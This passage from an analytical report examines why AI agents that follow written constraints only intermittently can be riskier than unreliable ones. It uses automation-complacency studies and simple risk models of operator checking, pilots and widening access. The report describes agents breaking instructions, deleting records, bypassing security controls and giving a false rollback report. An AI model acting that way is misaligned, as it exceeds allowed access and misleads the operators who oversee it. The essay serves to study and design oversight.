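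Differences in how often the automation fails, and in whether anyone sees it fail, probably explain much of the conflict between these findings and the research on complacency. In the experiments where people trusted an aid too little, it was typically wrong on at least one trial in ten, and often one in four, so they had plenty of chances to notice. An operator whose agent breaks a written constraint once in 500 tasks has few chances to notice, and many violations, such as reading a forbidden file, leave no obvious trace.

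In a survey by Mittal and colleagues covering 23 kinds of failure, the ones participants rated as most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control was near the top for severity, and only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced it. These ratings are opinions about noticeability, so they don't measure how many such failures people missed. But they make it likely that operators judge an agent mostly by its minor faults. An operator could be tired of an agent's flattery and sceptical of its prose, and still give it a token that can delete the company's records.

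Trusting an agent accurately is even harder when its adherence varies from task to task. In Zhang and Zhou's second experiment, differences in reliability between aids affected people's performance less when they received advice from several aids in random order than when they used one aid at a time. An operator has a similar difficulty with a single agent whose violation rate differs between short and long tasks, because their trust will probably settle at a level between those appropriate for each.

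## When intermittent compliance is more dangerous than none

If two agents have the same access, supervision and backups, and a violation by either does the same damage, the agent that breaks its instructions less often does less harm. Intermittent compliance can therefore be more dangerous than none only because of how the operator responds to it, such as by checking less, granting more access or letting backups lapse. It is more dangerous if that response does more harm than the extra compliance prevents.

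### Uncaught violations

With a violation rate *q*, a catch rate *d* and a cost *L* for each violation that gets through, the expected harm per task is

*q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

The two catch rates from the 1993 flight-simulation experiment, 82% and 33%, can illustrate the danger. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks and the operator catches 82% of the violations, 1.8 violations per 100 tasks go uncaught. If a more compliant agent breaks the rule in 5% of tasks but the operator catches only 33% of the violations, 3.35 go uncaught, almost twice as many. At that catch rate, the more compliant agent is safer only if it breaks the rule in less than about 2.7% of tasks.

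The experiment's two groups differed in whether the routine's reliability varied, so the experiment does not show that people catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer. Applying the lower catch rate to the better agent is therefore an assumption, and it is most plausible for an agent that is steadily reliable.

Better compliance results in more uncaught violations when the operator's miss rate, 1 − *d*, rises by a larger factor than the violation rate falls. Here the miss rate rises from 18% to 67%, a factor of 3.7, while the violation rate only halves. The miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so an agent with a violation rate below 1.8% would be safer than the first agent even if nobody checked its work.

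That ceiling matters because many operators start far below 82%. The testers in Anthropic's trial let 86.4% of the dangerous commands through. If people like them stopped looking, the number of uncaught violations would rise by only 16%, and an agent that broke its instructions 14% less often would offset the increase. Declining attention is mainly a problem when the supervisor was careful to begin with, because someone who approves prompts by reflex has little attention to lose.

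### More access and more work

The damage from wider access has no such limit. In the following invented example, an operator replaces an unreliable agent with a more reliable one, and then gives it wider access.

| | Tasks a year | Violation rate | Share caught | Cost per uncaught violation | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent, watched closely | 1,000 | 10% | 82% | $50 | $900 |
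| Better agent, watched less | 1,000 | 1% | 33% | $50 | $335 |
| The same agent with more work | 3,000 | 1% | 33% | $50 | $1,005 |
| The same agent with access to live records | 3,000 | 1% | 33% | $500 | $10,050 |

At first the better agent does about a third as much harm as the agent it replaced. By the last row it does eleven times as much, though it is no more likely to break its instructions. Its violation rate would have to fall to about 0.09% to bring the harm back to $900.

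Part of this increase may be worth accepting. Three times as many tasks should bring roughly three times the benefit, and an operator who knows the violation rate can decide that the work is worth $10,050 a year in damage. But granting access is a mistake if the operator would have refused it knowing the true rate, and operators who judge by their own clean record are likely to make that mistake.

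There is some evidence that operators loosen their controls with experience, including the growth in auto-approval among Claude Code users and Yue's move to her main account. But the Claude Code figures show what the agent may do without asking and don't measure how valuable the files are.

### An instruction that never works

If an agent ignores "do not delete anything" whenever it has something to delete, its operator finds out on the first trial, probably in a test folder, and never connects the agent to anything important. If the agent instead breaks the instruction once in 1,000 tasks, the first violation comes after about 1,000 tasks on average. By then the operator may have given it access to the live database and stopped checking that the backups work.

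A simple model shows which violation rates are the most dangerous. Suppose the operator runs a pilot of *m* tasks, and gives the agent access to valuable data only if it completes them all without a violation. The chance that the operator grants the access and then suffers at least one violation in the next *n* tasks is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup> × [1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

The first factor is the chance of passing the pilot, and the second is the chance of a violation afterwards. For a pilot of 100 tasks followed by 1,000 tasks with wide access, the results are:

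| Violation rate per task | Passes the pilot | Passes, then breaks the constraint with wide access |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.3% | 74% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 1% |

The risk is highest for agents with intermediate violation rates, peaking at 72% for an agent that breaks the constraint about once in 420 tasks. A much worse agent fails the pilot, and a much better one rarely breaks the constraint. Improving an agent can therefore make the operator less safe. An agent that improves from a 3% violation rate to 0.3% becomes about fifteen times as likely to pass the pilot and then break the constraint in deployment.

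A longer pilot lowers the maximum chance that an agent passes the pilot and then causes a violation. This maximum depends only on how long the pilot is relative to the period of wide access that follows. The chance is at most 25% if the two are equally long, and at most 11% if the pilot is three times as long. An operator can use these limits without knowing the agent's violation rate, as long as the rate stays the same after the pilot.

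Yue's was probably not, so her agent could have passed a pilot of any length on the small inbox. The model also assumes that the operator withholds access after one violation. Many operators rewrite the instructions instead, and if they then run a new pilot, the agent gets another chance to pass by luck. If the violation rate stays at 1% despite the rewrites, the agent has a 75% chance of passing at least one of three 100-task pilots.

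It is harder to show that confidence in an agent's rules leads people to neglect backups. PocketOS's own backup was badly out of date, but it is unclear whether such confidence contributed.

### Automated aids that are worse than no aid

According to these models, intermittent compliance could do more harm than none. Research on automated aids, such as alarms and programs that diagnose faults, provides the best evidence that people sometimes do worse with unreliable help than without it. The best-known figure is a reliability threshold of about 70%, below which an aid is more likely to hurt performance than improve it.

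The 70% figure comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) explains their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task both with an imperfect aid and without one. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid helped significantly, negative if it hurt significantly, and zero if it made no clear difference. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, measured as the share of all cases in which it was right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

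Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and replaced the scores with an effect size, *d*<sub>C</sub>, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Their line was

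*d*<sub>C</sub> = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. The confidence interval for that crossing ran from 39% to 72%, so the data are compatible with a threshold that hardly any product would fail to meet. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

The threshold also rests on very few studies. Only two of the 12 found that an aid hurt performance, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two, there would be no threshold to estimate. In most of these experiments, an imperfect aid was better than none. Both analyses also included only studies whose participants knew, from a warning or from experience in training, that their aid made mistakes. An operator who assumes that an agent will always follow an instruction lacks that knowledge and may do worse.

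*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…* puts the threshold below which an aid is worse than none at around 75% reliability, and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better without it. Zhang and colleagues, in their review of decision aids, suggest that people accept a flawed aid to save their attention for other tasks. Operators of AI agents have the same motive.

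Experience does not remove the problem. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation where controllers and pilots shared responsibility for decisions. A program helped them detect aircraft on conflicting paths. When the program worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lighter mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. This result concerns one conflict, so it does not show that they would have been better off without the program over a whole shift.

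A later study of certified controllers, by Rovira and Parasuraman, is more favourable to imperfect aids. According to figures that Rein and colleagues collected, an aid that was right 75% of the time significantly improved the controllers' performance, while one that was right 67% of the time made almost no difference. The kind of error may matter as much as the rate. The 75% aid's errors were all false alarms, while the 67% aid's were all missed conflicts, a third of the total. A violated constraint is more like a missed conflict, because nothing alerts the operator to it.

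Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which students flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer failed on some events. Students flying without it missed only 3% of those events, while students who had it did far worse, even though their instruments showed what was happening. They did badly when the computer gave no alert and worse when it gave wrong advice.

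An aid does the most harm in these events, so they cannot show whether the computer was harmful overall. The overall effect depends on how often it fails, how much it helps the rest of the time, and how much damage a failure does. If a failure means losing a database, a modest improvement on ordinary days may not make up for it.

### Automation that does more of the job

Failures may also be harder to handle when automation takes over more of the work. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that as automation did more, performance improved while it worked, but people did worse when it failed and they had to take over. The pattern was stronger in experiments comparing automation that only analysed a situation with automation that also chose what to do. An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out, so it is at the high end of this scale of automation.

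The meta-analysis measured how well people did a job by hand after a breakdown, which is a different skill from spotting a forbidden command. It bears most directly on recovery, as when PocketOS's staff had to reconstruct bookings by hand. Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection criteria for the 18 studies reasonable, but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a fairly complex system. They consider complex systems essentially unpredictable and would rather learn about them through observation. Operators should therefore treat the meta-analysis as a reason to rehearse recovery, not as a way to calculate how badly a recovery would go.

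The evidence is weaker for accepting a wrong proposal, the error that matters most when approving an agent's actions. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some students diagnosed faults by hand, and the others had one of three aids. One aid diagnosed the fault, another also recommended repairs, and the third carried out the repairs once the student agreed. All three improved performance. The first time an aid gave a wrong diagnosis, up to half of the students followed it, and how much of the job the aid did made no difference.

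Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who noticed the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while the others moved on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call checking information without taking it in "looking-but-not-seeing". Logs showing that an employee opened a proposed command before approving it are therefore only weak evidence that the employee took it in.

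### How far aids resemble constraints

An aid informs a person who does the job, while a constraint is supposed to limit an agent that does the job itself. A person without the aid works by hand, but an operator without the constraint has a less restrained agent, unless they decide not to deploy it. A reliability threshold for aids therefore cannot serve as a threshold for how often an agent must follow instructions. An agent that places headings correctly 70% of the time may be useful, but an agent that obeys a ban on deletions 70% of the time should not be connected to a database.

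How reliable an aid appears also depends on which cases people count. The aircraft program that Rein and colleagues assessed was well above the threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, including pairs that no controller would have worried about. If they counted none of these, it fell short. In one of the experiments they reviewed, an aid was right in 95% of cases but detected only 40% of the events it was meant to detect. An adherence rate is inflated in the same way if it includes tasks in which the agent had no reason to break the rule.

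The comparison is closer for a model that reviews commands, since it acts as a kind of alarm by flagging dangerous ones for a person to judge. An operator who reads only the flagged commands is in much the same position as a controller who waits for the program to report a conflict. For the constraint itself, the experiments support only the more limited claim that people who expect automation to handle a problem often fail to notice when it hasn't.

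### Where partial compliance helps

If the operator can undo a violation, an instruction that usually works is almost always worth having. Suppose an agent misfiles 10% of 5,000 invoices a year without an instruction and 2% with one, and each mistake costs $50 to correct. The instruction reduces the annual cost from $25,000 to $5,000. Both costs are calculated as if nobody checks the agent's work, so inattention cannot cancel the saving.

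The same is true of more serious harm if permissions limit what the agent can access. The operator may still become less attentive, but that effect is bounded. Each violation does the same amount of harm however much the operator trusts the agent, so a written constraint is safest where the operator relies on it least.

An agent that fails visibly may also keep its operator alert, as the routine's bad spells may have done for participants in the 1993 experiment. If so, an agent that breaks a trivial rule every few days could be safer to supervise than one that fails once a year, provided the operator treats the small failures as a sign of what else could go wrong. This won't work if the visible signs are misleading, as with the models that kept including incident numbers correctly while ignoring a prohibition.

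It is also uncertain how much a long record without failures makes people less careful. In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues varied how many correct diagnoses came before a wrong one. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the researchers expected. It suggests people may settle into a level of checking early, instead of slowly becoming less careful. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the experiment does not show what effect months without a failure would have.

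### Planned exposure to failures

The same experiment tested a remedy. Half of the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and every student was shown a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the early error followed the final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

After the early failure, the students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly. Those who had seen the failure and went on to the longer sessions opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen it. That gap seems too small to explain the whole difference in errors, so the early failure probably also made students think about what they were reading. Only eleven students made the error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but staging one failure is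 an easy precaution.

The staged failure has to resemble the one the operator fears. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008) trained 24 people to use a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that set off no alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missing alarms monitored the system better for faults it failed to report, but they were no better at checking its diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one.

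Fake dangerous commands may therefore teach staff to read an AI agent's commands without making them more sceptical of its reports. An operator who wants staff to question statements like the one Lemkin got about the rollback should include a false report in the training. To show what compaction can do, the operator could remove an instruction from an agent's context and let staff watch it work on a disposable mailbox. These applications go beyond the experiments, which involved fault diagnosis over a few hours, so an organisation should repeat the exercise later to see whether its staff still catch the planted errors.

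### Conditions that make it worse than none

A constraint that usually holds is most likely to do more harm than a useless one under the following conditions:

- The operator widens access as trust grows, and a violation with the wider access is expensive or irreversible. The increase in auto-approval among Claude Code users suggests that controls do loosen in this way. The operator can decide in advance what the agent may reach, enforce it with permissions, and treat every extension as a new decision that needs its own evidence.
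- Violations are rare enough for the agent to pass the pilot but common enough to happen soon afterwards. With a pilot of 100 tasks and 1,000 tasks to follow, the worst rates are around one in 400. The operator can lengthen the pilot, or grant wide access for a shorter period before reviewing it. If the agent fails, the operator should count the failed pilot along with any later ones.
- The constraint fails in circumstances that the pilot did not include, as Yue's did. A longer pilot of the same kind is no help here. The operator can test the agent on a full copy of the real data, in sessions of the real length.
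- The supervisor is careful at first, has other work to do, and sees only good behaviour. The 1993 experiment and the controllers' missed conflict both point to this danger. Planned failures of the right kind can help, and so can asking for approval only when an action could do serious harm.
- A violation leaves no obvious trace, while everything the operator does see looks normal. Mittal and colleagues' participants expected the most serious failures to be among the hardest to notice. A program that searches the logs for the forbidden action itself, such as any deletion without a matching approval, doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious.
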